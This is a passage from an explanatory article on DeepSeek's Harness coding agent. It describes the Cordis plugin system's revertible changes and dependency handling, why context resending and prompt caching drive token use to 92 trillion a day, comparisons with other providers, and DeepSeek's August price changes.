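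The prototype's default settings are also more cautious than the article suggests. Pogorelec (2026), in *DeepSeek open-sources Super-Agent, a coding agent that watches team chats for work*, explains that the prototype acts on explicit requests from people on an approved list. If it notices other possible work in a chat, it only records that it would have accepted the job. The team can review these records before allowing it to act on such messages. By default, a person also has to merge its changes into the project.

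## How do its plugins fit together?

The parts of Harness are plugins that run on Cordis, so a user can replace one of them, even the loop that repaired label.ts, without restarting the rest.

### "Everything is a plugin"

According to DeepSeek's page for the August preview, developers can replace Harness's models, tools, skills, sessions, sandboxes, storage, loops, scheduling and user interface through configuration, without changing its source code. By contrast, most programs that accept plugins have a fixed core and let outside developers add to it only in certain places.

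The loop is the most unusual item on that list. When noze read the source code on August 16, the loop took up four lines of a 451-line configuration file. A developer who wanted a second agent to review every step could write a different loop and name it in those four lines. *Deep Dive into DeepSeek's Latest Harness, DSH* (2026), which compares the source code of Harness and Codex, found no equivalent in Codex, whose loop is part of the compiled program. Codex can run outside code at set points, such as just before a request to the model, but changing the order of the steps requires modifying Codex and rebuilding it.

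The word "plugin" also means different things in the two products. A Codex plugin is a folder of files, such as written instructions and settings for starting other programs, which Codex reads as needed. A Harness plugin is usually code that runs inside Harness, keeps its own data in memory and can call other plugins directly. InfoQ's *The Open-Sourcing of DeepSeek Harness Opens the Door to Modular, Unbundled AI* (2026) describes Harness plugins as isolated, which is true only in the sense that developers can replace each one separately. The plugins all run in one process (a running program with its own memory), so Cordis alone cannot contain a malicious plugin.

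Plugins work together mainly through services, which are named sets of functions that one plugin provides and others use. In Habr's example, one plugin provides a file access service, and tools use it to read and edit files. If a developer swaps that plugin for one that works on a remote machine, the tools need no changes.

However, DeepSeek invites developers to replace only some of the parts. noze found a table in the documentation that lists 56 services, of which DeepSeek marks 26 as intended extension points and 29 as core. The loop has its own label. The session log is marked as core, although DeepSeek's product page lists sessions among the replaceable parts. Developers can still replace the log, but DeepSeek presumably takes less care to keep such replacements working from one version to the next.

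### Removing plugins and connecting them

In an August 2026 paper, Shi and colleagues describe two problems with replacing parts of a running program. First, when a user removes a plugin, the program must undo everything the plugin did to the rest of the system. The paper calls this temporal composability. Second, plugins may depend on one another, so the program must keep them coordinated as they appear, disappear or change, which the paper calls spatial composability.

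The paper uses Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor, as an example of an established plugin system. VS Code runs all its extensions in one shared process. Users can add an extension at any time, but VS Code cannot unload a single extension's code, so removing one means restarting the process and interrupting all the others. Extensions without code, such as colour themes, can be removed without a restart. On June 9, 2026, Shi and colleagues checked the 100 most-installed extensions and found that 87 contained executable code.

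Only 7 of the 100 declared a dependency on another extension that does not come with VS Code. The paper attributes this to VS Code's design, which steers extensions toward a fixed set of places to add commands, views and language features, and gives them no safe way to use one another's functions. This explanation is reasonable, but the makers of popular extensions may also prefer not to rely on strangers' code.

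Restarting an editor occasionally is a small nuisance. A restart discards whatever the process held in memory, such as open connections and half-finished calculations, and rebuilding this can take from seconds to minutes. Shi and colleagues were considering a harder case, an agent harness that rewrites its own parts while it works, as Harness did on a small scale when it wrote and installed a Pomodoro timer for a user. A harness that restarted after every such change would keep interrupting its tasks, and a faulty change could disable the program needed to repair it.

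### An inverse for every change

A plugin changes the rest of Harness through ctx, a shared object it receives from Cordis when it starts. (The name is short for "context", but ctx is unrelated to the text a model receives.) For every change, the plugin's author supplies an inverse, a function that undoes the change.

Suppose the Pomodoro plugin opens a floating window and then starts a clock that updates the window every second. The code for the clock could look like this:

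```
ctx.effect(() => {
  const clock = setInterval(updateWindow, 1000)
  return () => clearInterval(clock)
})
```

The second line starts the clock. The third returns a function that stops it, and Cordis stores this function. The plugin author writes the action and the code that undoes it in the same place, whereas in VS Code, clean-up code normally goes in a separate function, where it is easier to forget a step. For common changes, such as adding a tool, Harness supplies the undo code.

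When the user removes the plugin, Cordis runs the stored inverses from newest to oldest, so it stops the clock and then closes the window. If it closed the window first, the clock might tick once more and try to update a window that no longer existed.

The paper states this rule mathematically. It writes Γ for the set of possible states of the shared environment. An ordinary change is a function from Γ to Γ, but a revertible change returns two things, a new state and an inverse:

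e : Γ → Γ × (Γ → Γ)

If the current state is γ, then e returns a new state δ and an inverse g, and the inverse must satisfy g(δ) = γ. Now suppose a plugin makes n changes, which take the environment from γ₀ through γ₁, γ₂ and so on to γₙ. Each inverse leads back by one step, so gᵢ(γᵢ) = γᵢ₋₁, and together they lead back to the start:

g₁(g₂(… gₙ(γₙ) …)) = γ₀

The innermost function runs first, and it belongs to the last change.

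An inverse only has to work from the state that its own change produced, which makes it fairly easy to write. For example, a plugin that switches the interface to black can save the old colour first and return a function that restores it.

The colour example also shows how several plugins can conflict. Suppose plugin A changes the colour from white to black, and plugin B then changes it to blue. If the user removes A first, its inverse restores white and wipes out B's blue. When the user later removes B, its inverse restores black, even though plugin A, which set it to black, is gone. Because users may remove plugins in any order, Shi and colleagues require the changes of different plugins to be independent, which means that their order must not affect the result. A single colour setting fails this condition, but a shared list meets it if each plugin adds and removes only its own entry.

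### Starting and stopping in step

A plugin's author lists the services the plugin needs, and Cordis starts it once other running plugins provide all of them, so the order of plugins in the configuration file does not matter. 小马过河R (2026) shows in *不只是又一个 Agent 框架* that an author can also look up a service without listing it. The plugin then starts even if that service is missing, and its code has to handle the absence.

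Whenever a service appears or disappears, Cordis checks the plugins that need it. Cordis identifies each provider by a number it never reuses. If a different plugin takes over a service, the plugins that use it restart, even if the new provider offers exactly the same thing.

Stopping a provider takes more care, because the plugins that use it may need it for their own clean-up. For example, a plugin that borrowed a database connection has to return it to the provider. Cordis therefore marks the provider as unavailable but leaves it working until every plugin that uses it has stopped, and then runs the provider's inverses.

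A simplified version of the paper's algorithms looks like this:

```
to start a plugin:
    for each change the plugin makes:
        make the change
        put its inverse on top of the plugin's undo pile
    mark the plugin as available

to stop a plugin:
    mark the plugin as unavailable
    wait until every plugin that uses it has stopped
    until the undo pile is empty:
        take the top inverse off the pile and run it

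whenever a plugin becomes available or unavailable:
    for each plugin that needs one of its services:
        if it is running with a provider that is now unavailable:
            stop it
        if it is not running and all its services are available:
            start it
```

This kind of waiting often causes deadlock, in which two parts of a program wait for each other forever. Cordis avoids it by marking the provider as unavailable before the wait begins. From then on, no new plugin can start using the provider, and those already using it have to stop. A clean-up function that never finished would presumably still block everything waiting for it.

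Two plugins that each need a service from the other will never start. Cordis can predict this from their lists of services. The paper suggests splitting such plugins into smaller ones. For example, a server may need an access controller to check incoming requests, while the access controller needs the server so that administrators can change its rules. A developer can reduce each to a core that needs nothing from the other, then write two more plugins that use both cores, one to check requests and one to handle rule changes. The drawback is that, in the worst case, the number of plugins grows with the square of the number of interacting parts.

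### Replacing the storage plugin

Suppose Harness keeps its session logs in text files, and a user wants to keep them in an SQLite database instead. In this simplified example, a file plugin provides a service called storage, and a session plugin uses it. When the session plugin started, it opened a log through the storage service and then added a listener, a function that writes each new message to the log. The user replaces the name of the file plugin in the configuration with that of an SQLite plugin, and the following happens:

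1. Cordis marks the file plugin as unavailable. The plugin still works, but it no longer counts as a provider of storage.
2. The session plugin now lacks a service it needs, so Cordis begins to stop it. If other plugins use the session plugin, as the loop probably would, Cordis stops those first.
3. Cordis runs the session plugin's inverses. It removes the listener, so no more messages arrive, and then closes the log. Closing the log saves any remaining entries, which is possible because the file plugin is still working.
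4. No running plugin uses the file plugin any longer, so Cordis runs its inverses and withdraws the storage service.
5. Cordis starts the SQLite plugin, which opens its database and provides storage.
6. The session plugin has everything it needs again. Cordis starts it from the beginning, followed by the plugins that use it.

The Pomodoro timer keeps running throughout because it does not use storage. But if an agent's loop had to stop in the middle of a turn, the user would probably have to resume the session afterwards. Cordis also doesn't move any data, so the old logs stay in their text files and the new database starts empty unless somebody writes code to copy the logs over.

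If the SQLite plugin cannot open its database, Cordis undoes whatever the plugin had already done and marks it as failed. It does not retry, and the session plugin stays inactive until storage is available again. When a developer saves a new version of a plugin, Cordis can swap it in immediately. If a syntax error prevents the new code from loading, Cordis restores the previous version.

Shi and colleagues also describe a way to avoid the interruption. A third plugin, which they call a broker, provides storage to the session plugin by passing each request to one of several storage plugins. The session plugin depends only on the broker, so it can keep running while the user adds the SQLite plugin and removes the file plugin.

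### What Cordis cannot check or undo

Cordis runs whatever inverse the plugin's author supplies and does not check that it works. If the Pomodoro plugin lacks code to stop its clock, the clock keeps ticking after the user removes the plugin, and reinstalling the plugin starts a second clock. In an August tutorial on Harness plugins, the Chinese cloud company Qiniu lists repeated behaviour after a reload as a common fault and attributes it to missing clean-up code.

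Plugin authors must also make sure that their changes are independent of other plugins' changes, and Cordis does not check this either. The paper's proofs depend on both conditions. Its most useful result is that once the system has settled, its state depends only on the final configuration, not on how it got there. A user who tries three storage plugins and goes back to the original one should end up with the same running system as before. But the theorem applies to a mathematical model in which every author follows the rules and no plugin fails to start.

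The software is also less strict about the order of clean-up than the equation. Cordis runs the steps of a single registered change in reverse order, but it starts a plugin's separate clean-up functions concurrently, so a slow one may still be running when the next begins. Qiniu therefore advises authors to put steps that must run in order in the same clean-up function. The session plugin in the storage example would need to do this, or the log might close while the listener was still writing to it.

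Even a perfect inverse cannot recall data that has left the system. The paper distinguishes between opening a channel and sending something through it. Cordis can close a network connection that a plugin opened, but it cannot retrieve the messages the plugin sent. It also cannot fully undo writing a file that other programs can read, since one of them may already have acted on the contents. A plugin's author can delay sending until a change is certain to last, or compensate afterwards, for example by refunding a payment. A refund restores the customer's balance, but both transactions remain on the bank statement.

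This limit matters a great deal for an agent because much of its useful work changes the outside world. If a user removes an email plugin, Cordis removes the plugin's tools and closes its connections, but the emails the agent has already sent remain in the recipients' inboxes.

### Koishi

The main evidence that this design works comes from Koishi, an open-source framework for chatbots. Koishi runs on Cordis and gathered more than 4,000 community plugins in four years. Some connect it to messaging services, some store data, and others add features for users. An administrator can disable a plugin from Koishi's console without restarting the bot. If the administrator switches to a different storage system, only the plugins that use storage restart. The plugins' developers mostly do not know one another and coordinate only through the services their plugins share.

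Koishi therefore shows that many people can write plugins for this system, and that a large collection of them can work together. It is weaker evidence that plugins clean up fully when removed, because Shi and colleagues did not count how often they failed to. They acknowledge that the case study is observational, covers one community and one programming language, and does not compare Cordis with another design. They have not yet measured how much Cordis slows a program down or whether it saves developers time. Koishi also uses version 3 of Cordis, whereas the paper presents version 4, which has a redesigned loader and refined rules for changes and dependencies.

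It is also unclear how many Harness users need live replacement. *Deep Dive into DeepSeek's Latest Harness, DSH* looked for an everyday task in which live replacement gave Harness a decisive advantage over Codex, and found none. Switching to a different search service in Codex means changing two lines and restarting, which takes two or three seconds. A live swap matters only if a part holds information in memory from one turn to the next and does not save it in the session log. The best example it found was the part that decides which older text to keep in the model's context.

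This is convincing for someone with one session open, particularly since the Harness log makes it easy to resume after a restart. It is less convincing for someone running several long tasks, because a restart would interrupt them all. The author also makes an exception for agents that write new parts for themselves, including new loops, and considers Harness the only product with all the machinery for this. Such agents were also the paper's motivating case, so Cordis may be more useful to agents running on Harness than to most of the people who use it.

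### Packages and configuration

A basic plugin is a file of code with a function called apply, which Cordis runs when the plugin starts. The example plugin in Qiniu's tutorial adds a tool that counts the characters and lines in a text. The file lists one required service, called tools, and its apply function registers the new tool with a description for the model. The model can then call the new tool the way it calls bash or read. When the user removes the plugin, the tool disappears from the list that Harness sends to the model.

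To share the plugin, the author puts it in a bundle, a package that Harness can install. Qiniu's bundle has three files. One contains the code, and another gives the package's name and version and points to the third, a patch that adds the plugin to the user's configuration:

```
- insert:
    - id: text-stats
      name: dsh-text-stats
```

A user can install the bundle with a single command, which also names a profile. A profile is a saved configuration for one way of running Harness, such as "web" for the browser interface or "headless" for a single task without an interface.

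Harness builds its final configuration in layers, with later layers overriding earlier ones. It starts with the bundles in the profile, then applies the user's changes to that profile, their changes to all profiles on the machine, and finally any patches named in the start command. Qiniu warns that Harness replaces a plugin's settings as a whole instead of merging them. If a bundle sets a web address and a time limit, and the user's patch contains only a new time limit, the address is lost. Users can print the final configuration to check for such mistakes.

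The configuration can also give groups of plugins separate copies of the same service. In an example by 小马过河R, two groups each have their own shell, one with a 5-second limit on commands and the other with a 60-second limit. Plugins in both groups request "shell", and Cordis connects each plugin to its group's copy.

Cordis matches a plugin to a service by name, without checking that the service has the functions the plugin needs. If a new version of the storage service renames a function, an old session plugin will still start but fail when it calls the function by its old name. Two developers may also choose the same name for unrelated services. Cordis leaves version checks to package managers, the programs that download and install code. These can block a combination that an author has declared incompatible, but only if authors number their versions consistently.

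Harness is changing fast enough to make this a practical problem. A few weeks after the first release, a community tracker listed 12 popular plugins that failed to install or start on recent versions, according to PyPI's *dshpkg*, the page of an outside tool for auditing plugins. The page does not give the causes, but changes in Harness are a likely one. Version 0.1.5, released in September, standardised the points where plugins attach, as reported in TechNode's *DeepSeek releases Harness 0.1.5 with V4.1 Flash support* (2026). This should help plugins that follow the new standard, although DeepSeek still promised a more stable interface in November.

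Rotifer, a project that helps agents find and install new capabilities, avoided most of the problem by putting no code of its own inside Harness. Its bundle consists of four skills and two configuration entries. One entry gives the location of the skills to a plugin that comes with Harness. The other sets Harness's own MCP plugin to start Rotifer's server as a separate program, which offers the model ten tools. DeepSeek maintains both plugins, so Rotifer has much less to repair when Harness changes. However, the descriptions of the ten tools add 6,736 bytes to every request, by Rotifer's measurement.

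## Why does it use 92 trillion tokens a day?

Harness uses so many tokens mainly because it resends the whole context to the model at every step. In a long session, almost all of the tokens are text the model has already received, which DeepSeek can process with far less computation than new text.

### Sixty million tokens per user

Dividing 92 trillion tokens by 1.54 million users gives about 60 million tokens per user per day, matching Zhang's estimate. If 1.54 million is a weekly average and the token figure is for November 4 alone, there were probably about 1.76 million users that day, and the result is closer to 52 million. Nobody reads or writes nearly that much. A person reading 250 words a minute for 24 hours would finish 360,000 words, or roughly half a million tokens.

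A single agent could not write 60 million tokens in a day either. 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026) describes tests by a Chinese research institute in which Chinese models wrote an average of 78 tokens a second in August. At that speed, 60 million tokens would take almost nine days. Even OpenAI's fastest mode for Codex, which writes up to 300 tokens a second according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI开发者工具升级* (2026), could write only about 26 million a day. Unless the average user keeps nine agents writing nonstop, most of the 60 million must be input, the text that Harness sends to the model.

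### The same text, 200 times

The model retains nothing from a session between requests, so Harness sent the programmer's sentence, the standing instructions and the list of tools five times during the repair of label.ts.

A simple formula gives the total. Let c be the number of tokens in the first request, and let d be the number that each step adds, including both the model's reply and the tool results. The first request then contains c tokens, the second c + d and the third c + 2d. After n steps, the total input is:

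n·c + d·n(n − 1)/2

The first term counts the starting text, which Harness sends n times. The second counts the text added at each step. Harness sends the text from the first step n − 1 times, the text from the second step n − 2 times, and so on down to zero for the last step, for a total of n(n − 1)/2.

Suppose the first request has 20,000 tokens, each step adds 2,000, and the session takes 200 steps:

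200 × 20,000 + 2,000 × (200 × 199)/2 = 4,000,000 + 39,800,000 = 43,800,000

The last request contains 20,000 + 199 × 2,000 = 418,000 tokens, less than half of the limit for V4-Pro. It includes everything Harness sent during the session, so the other 43.4 million tokens, 99% of the total, were repeats. The model's own writing adds little to the total. If its replies make up 500 of the 2,000 tokens added at each step, it writes 100,000 tokens in the whole session.

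These values are invented, but the pattern holds for any session that keeps adding to its context. With the same c and d, sessions of different lengths look like this:

| Steps | Context in the last request | Total input | Share of repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28,000 | 120,000 | 77% |
| 50 | 118,000 | 3.45 million | 97% |
| 100 | 218,000 | 11.9 million | 98% |
| 200 | 418,000 | 43.8 million | 99% |
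| 400 | 818,000 | 167.6 million | 99.5% |

Doubling the length of a long session nearly quadruples the tokens, because the second term grows with the square of the number of steps. A user would need about 500 five-step repairs to reach 60 million tokens, but only one session of about 235 steps. At 20 seconds a step, that session would last less than an hour and a half.

Real sessions are less regular, since one command may return ten words and the next 10,000. A long result also adds more tokens the earlier it arrives. If the agent opens a 10,000-token file at step 10 of 200, Harness sends the file 190 times, which adds 1.9 million tokens. Opening it at step 190 adds only 100,000.

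Plugins that add tools increase c. Rotifer's tool descriptions add perhaps 1,700 tokens to each request, or about 340,000 tokens over 200 requests, even if the model never uses the tools.

Compaction reduces token use. If Harness replaced the context with a 30,000-token summary after 100 steps, the 200 steps would take about 25 million tokens, including the request for the summary, instead of 43.8 million.

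### How the prompt cache works

Before a model writes anything, it processes the context by calculating intermediate results for every token. Each token's results depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two requests that begin with the same text have the same results for that part. DeepSeek saves these results in a prompt cache after the first request and loads them for the next one.

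Caching works well for agents because each request is normally the previous one with something added at the end. In the 200th request of the example, 416,000 tokens can come from the cache and only 2,000 are new. Over the whole session, the model processes 418,000 tokens of input instead of 43.8 million. 雷峰网's *DeepSeek 为什么把缓存涨了 11 倍* gives a similar example, in which developers ask an agent 50 questions a day about a 500,000-token program, sending 25 million tokens in total. If 90% of the context comes from the cache after the first question, the model processes only about 3 million.

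DeepSeek compares each new request with the stored one from the beginning and counts everything after the first difference as new text, even if the difference is a single extra space. 雷峰网 lists developers' most common mistakes, such as putting the current time or a user's ID at the start of the instructions. In the 200-step example, including the current time at the top of every request would make the model process all 43.8 million tokens, about 100 times as many as necessary. Some harnesses also insert tool results into the middle of the context, so the cache can't be used for anything after them.

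Harness's append-only log should help here. Compaction breaks the match, but the summary is short and the model has to process it only once. Installing a plugin mid-session could require more processing. If the list of tools comes before the conversation, as it usually does, a new tool changes the text near the beginning, and the model has to process the whole conversation again, even though Cordis can add the plugin without restarting Harness.

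Storing the results takes a lot of memory. According to 雷峰网, DeepSeek's V4 models combine the results for neighbouring tokens, 4 at a time in some parts of the model and 128 in others, which reduces the size of the results by more than 95%. The results for a million tokens then take up about 10 gigabytes, so the final context in the example needs about 4 gigabytes. DeepSeek keeps the results it uses often in the fast memory of its graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run the model, and moves the rest to ordinary solid-state drives.

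Caching can fail at busy times. When too many long requests arrive at once, they push each other's results out of fast memory, and the servers spend their time moving data instead of running the model. 雷峰网 describes a test of V4 under extreme load in which two long requests displaced their shared opening text. A user who sent a second message a minute later would have had to wait while the model processed everything again. The share of tokens that come from the cache is therefore lower than the share that are repeats, though DeepSeek has not published the cached share for Harness.

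Other companies have caches too, with different rules. Anthropic has developers mark which parts of a request to cache, and OpenAI added an option in October to keep cached parts for 12 hours.

### Does the 92 trillion include cached tokens?

In its announcement, DeepSeek did not divide the 92 trillion into cached input, new input and output, or state whether cached tokens count as consumption. The difference could be a factor of ten or a hundred:

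| Share of tokens from the cache | New tokens, if the 92 trillion includes cached ones | All tokens, if the 92 trillion excludes cached ones |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.2 trillion | 920 trillion |
| 95% | 4.6 trillion | 1,840 trillion |
| 99% | 0.92 trillion | 9,200 trillion |

The 92 trillion figure almost certainly includes cached tokens. Otherwise, the average user would give the model 60 million tokens of new text every day, equal to 143 sessions of 200 steps each. The totals in the last column are also too large to believe, because even the smallest is nearly twice the roughly 500 trillion tokens a day that 金融界 reports for all of China in June.

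The 60 million tokens per user probably include between 0.6 million and 6 million that the model had to process or write, while the rest came from the cache. That is still a lot of text, but an agent can reach that amount fairly easily by reading a few hundred files and the output of as many commands.

### Subagents, scheduled tasks and heavy users

Subagents can reduce the tokens needed for a given amount of work. One agent that took 200 steps would use 43.8 million tokens, while one agent and four subagents that took 40 steps each would use 11.8 million, because their contexts stay short. But subagents can work at the same time, so a user who would have waited an hour for one result can start several more tasks in that hour. The effect of subagents on the daily total depends on how much extra work people give them, and DeepSeek has published nothing about this.

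Scheduled tasks increase the total more directly. A 50-step task that runs every hour uses 83 million tokens a day, more than the average user does. DeepSeek's super-agent could increase use further, but its public version came out only days before the November figures, so it can't have contributed much to them.

The low price of cached text also encouraged people to send more of it. 雷峰网 writes that developers put entire programs, long logs and collections of industry documents into the context because resending them cost almost nothing until DeepSeek raised the price in August.

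Tian Feng, a former dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Zhang that the estimate of 60 million tokens per user suggests a move from single questions and answers toward long tasks that agents do on their own. Nobody could use that many tokens by asking a chatbot questions. But the average does not mean that agents typically work all day, because a session of an hour or two can use 60 million tokens.

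The average of 60 million tokens a day is also a poor guide to typical use, because a small number of very heavy users can raise it a lot. Suppose that 5% of Harness's users, or 77,000 people, use a billion tokens a day each, about as many as 23 sessions of 200 steps. They use 77 trillion in total, which leaves 15 trillion for the other 95%, or about 10 million each. The average is still 60 million, although hardly anyone uses that amount.

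Accounts of this size exist at Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, where more than 200 companies each use over a trillion tokens a year, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026). That is an average of at least 2.7 billion a day each. DeepSeek might count a company like this as one extremely active user. The median, the amount that half of users exceed, would be much more informative, but DeepSeek has not released it.

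DeepSeek has not released an earlier token figure for Harness either, so it is impossible to tell whether use per person rose or fell while the number of users grew 5.7-fold. New users who came for office work might well have lowered it, since a report or a spreadsheet probably takes fewer steps than a large change to a program.

### Comparison with other services

Zhang reported that OpenRouter handled about 210 trillion tokens across all its customers and models between November 2 and 8. Harness's total for the same week would be about 644 trillion, three times as much. OpenRouter has probably grown since then. Its customers used 116 trillion tokens on Chinese models that week, and EconoTimes' *China's AI Models Record 165.94 Trillion Token Calls as Global Volume Rises* (2026) reports 166 trillion for November 23 to 29, in what appears to be the same series.

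The available figure for OpenCode, another open-source coding agent, covers only one model, DeepSeek's V4 Flash. The model processed 8 trillion tokens there on August 1, according to TechNode, and 5 trillion of these were from free trials. Free use probably explains little of Harness's 92 trillion, since DeepSeek's credit for desktop users had expired by then.

Google said on October 28 that its model APIs were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, 40% more than three months earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). That is about 46 trillion a day, half as many as Harness uses. The figure covers only requests from customers' programs. Google's total use is much larger because its own products, such as Search and the Gemini app, also run on these models.

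ByteDance's latest figure, from June, is more than 180 trillion tokens a day for its Doubao models, 证券时报 reported. The company attributed the growth to coding, agents and video generation, so the figure includes tokens that represent pieces of video as well as text.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a recent total. In March, the Chinese outlet LatePost reported that OpenAI, Google and ByteDance were the only companies to have passed 100 trillion tokens a day (CnTechPost, *ByteDance daily token usage tops 100 trillion as AI race heats up*, 2026). This is the best available evidence, but it gives only a lower limit for OpenAI and is more than eight months old.

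The estimate of 500 trillion a day for China in June comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute. It is nearly four times the figure for December 2025, which puts December at about 130 trillion. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) explains that the estimate measures total processing, and partly attributes the growth to agents that repeatedly read their context. However, China's National Data Administration gave only 140 trillion for March, according to CnTechPost. The two institutions probably count different things. Otherwise, use barely grew from December to March and then more than tripled by June, and ByteDance alone had passed 100 trillion by March.

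An even narrower count, covering models that customers used through public cloud services in China, came to 1,944 trillion tokens for all of 2025, 证券时报 reported. Harness would reach that number in three weeks, but the comparison is not very meaningful because the count apparently leaves out most of what AI companies use in their own products. China Telecom, one of the country's largest telephone companies, processed more than 120 trillion tokens in October, according to *中国电信董事长柯瑞文：10月Token调用规模超120万亿* (杨, 2026). That is more than the Harness figure, but it covers a whole month rather than a day.

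The following table converts these figures to tokens per day:

| Service | Date (2026) | Tokens per day | Relative to Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness, official API only | November 4 | 92 trillion | 1 |
| China Telecom | October | about 4 trillion | 0.04 |
| OpenRouter, all models | November 2 to 8 | 30 trillion | 0.33 |
| Google, model APIs only | October | 46 trillion | 0.5 |
| OpenAI | March | over 100 trillion | at least 1.1 |
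| ByteDance, Doubao models | June | over 180 trillion | at least 2 |
| China as a whole | June | about 500 trillion | 5.4 |

Harness is therefore one of the larger known users of tokens in the world. The ratios are rough because usage has certainly risen since the older figures were published, companies divide text into tokens in different ways, and it is unclear from the reports how each company counts cached tokens. A service whose customers mostly run agents will also have a higher total than one that answers short questions, even if both do the same amount of computing.

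For the same reason, we can't conclude that Harness accounts for a fifth of China's AI use. The 92 trillion is a November figure that includes users abroad, while the 500 trillion is from June. CGTN's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026, says report* (2026) gives a full-year forecast that averages 274 trillion a day. Use in June was already almost twice that, so the total by November was probably even higher and Harness's share of it smaller.

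### Computing power and electricity

There seems to be no published estimate of how many chips or how much electricity Harness's users require. An outsider can't calculate either figure from the 92 trillion tokens, because a cached token takes far less computing than a new one. If 90% of the tokens come from the cache, DeepSeek's servers have to process ten times as many new tokens as they would if 99% did. DeepSeek has also not published how much electricity its models use per token.

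Cached tokens still require some work. Each time the model writes a new token, it reads the stored results for the earlier text, so writing becomes slower and more expensive as the context grows. The servers must also store those results and move them to the right chip. 雷峰网 argues that storing and moving data account for a growing share of the cost of running models, while calculation is becoming cheaper.

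At its figure of 10 gigabytes per million tokens, storing one context of 418,000 tokens for each of the 1.54 million users would take about 6.4 million gigabytes. That would fit on about 420 of the 15-terabyte drives that 雷峰网 uses as an example, a modest number for a company of DeepSeek's size. Moving the data is much harder. If nearly all of the 92 trillion tokens were cached and the servers loaded the results from the drives for every request, they would have to move about 920 million gigabytes a day, or more than 10,000 gigabytes every second. The real amount must be lower because DeepSeek keeps frequently used results in fast memory, but that memory is expensive and limited.

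Agents need more computing power than chatbots, but the difference is smaller than Harness's 60 million tokens per user suggests. 凤凰网's November article on Harness called that figure the first evidence of how much computing power agents need. Ten short questions and answers in a chat window might come to 10,000 tokens, not counting repeats. If repeats are left out for Harness too, its average user needs about 60 to 600 times as many. Comparing the full 60 million with the same 10,000 would give 6,000 times.

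## Who pays for the tokens, and why is the software free?

Users buy the tokens from whichever company runs the model they have connected to Harness. Amplifying notes that the free program comes with no fixed token allowance. According to the research firm Sacra, customers of DeepSeek's official API top up a balance in advance, and DeepSeek deducts the price of each request from it.

A small job like the five-step repair of label.ts, with 120,000 tokens of input and perhaps 2,500 of output, costs about 2.5 cents with V4-Pro outside busy hours. With V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek's cheaper model, it costs less than a cent.

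### DeepSeek's prices

DeepSeek has separate prices for cached input, new input and output. It charges the peak rate from 9:00 to 12:00 and from 14:00 to 18:00 Beijing time, Monday to Friday, and half as much at all other times. In early November, a million tokens cost:

| | V4.1 Flash, off-peak | V4.1 Flash, peak | V4-Pro, off-peak | V4-Pro, peak | V4-Pro before August 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
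| Cached input | about $0.003 | about $0.006 | $0.022 | $0.044 | $0.0036 |
| New input | $0.15 | $0.30 | $0.66 | $1.32 | $0.435 |
| Output | $0.60 | $1.20 | $1.98 | $3.96 | $0.87 |

The current V4-Pro prices come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. They date from August and appear unchanged as of November. Merge's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, which compares companies that sell access to that model, gives DeepSeek's peak prices for new input and output. The cached price for V4.1 Flash is inferred from another seller, Telnyx, which matches DeepSeek's peak prices for new input and output and charges $0.006 for cached input. The inferred price fits 智东西's estimate that 6 yuan would buy about 122 million tokens of agent work at off-peak prices.

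The peak hours are Chinese office hours, so a programmer in New York who works from nine to five never pays the peak rate. In DeepSeek's example, Harness starts a weekly report at 17:00 on Fridays, which is during a peak period. Moving it to 18:00 would halve its price.

### The August price rise

In May, DeepSeek made a 75% discount on its V4 models permanent and set off a price war in China, according to *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026). At the end of June, it announced it would charge double at peak times. Developers argued about the plan. *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (DIGITIMES, 2026) compared it to electricity markets.

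On August 13, the day it released Harness, DeepSeek announced price increases that went much further than the June plan. Even the off-peak rates were higher than the old ones. *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* (Moon, 2026) and *DeepSeek Introduces Peak-Hour Pricing That Quadruples Current Levels* (PYMNTS, 2026) both described the rise as roughly fourfold. That is about right for peak output prices, but V4-Pro's peak price for cached input rose twelvefold, and agents use far more cached input than any other type of token.

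Some observers had expected a large price increase. Wang Chao, the founder of a Chinese think tank, told 北京商报 (*闲时最高涨5倍 DeepSeek告别“极致性价比”*, 2026) that higher prices were one way to keep the service usable once large customers arrived. APIYI, which resells access to models, pointed out that an individual developer could move batch jobs to after midnight, but a reseller had to decide before the deadline what to charge its own customers.

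According to 张's *报道：DeepSeek年化营收突破10亿美元，计划在10月底前完成第二轮融资*, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, later told investors that the increase had not driven customers away. This may be true, but customers can stay and still use less, switch to a cheaper model or wait until evening. DeepSeek also softened the increase in September with V4.1 Flash, which costs less than V4 Flash did after the August rise.

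### What 60 million tokens cost

The average Harness user's 60 million tokens a day could cost from 34 cents to more than $13. The table shows the price for three assumed mixes of cached input, new input and output.

| Cached / new / output | V4.1 Flash, off-peak | V4.1 Flash, peak | V4-Pro, off-peak | V4-Pro, peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% / 0.75% / 0.25% | $0.34 | $0.67 | $1.90 | $3.80 |
| 95% / 4% / 1% | $0.89 | $1.78 | $4.03 | $8.05 |
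| 90% / 8% / 2% | $1.60 | $3.20 | $6.73 | $13.46 |

For example, the first mix consists of 59.4 million cached tokens, 0.45 million new ones and 0.15 million of output. With V4-Pro at off-peak prices, that comes to:

59.4 × $0.022 + 0.45 × $0.66 + 0.15 × $1.98 = $1.307 + $0.297 + $0.297 = $1.90

Without the discount for cached text, the same day's work would cost about $40.

The first mix is probably closest to ordinary agent work. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek Harness，“杀死”Agent黑箱* describes a test the day after the release in which 99% of V4-Pro's input in Harness came from the cache, compared with 98% in Claude Code the day before. This was one demanding task, so it is weak evidence about the average user, but a high share is expected in long sessions, where nearly all the input is repeated text.

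The August price rise brought the largest percentage increases for developers who had organised their requests to make the most of the cache, although they still paid the least. Before the rise, the first mix cost 54 cents with V4-Pro at any hour, so its price rose 3.5-fold off-peak and sevenfold at peak times. The price of the third mix rose only about twofold off-peak and fourfold at peak times.

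### An estimate of daily sales

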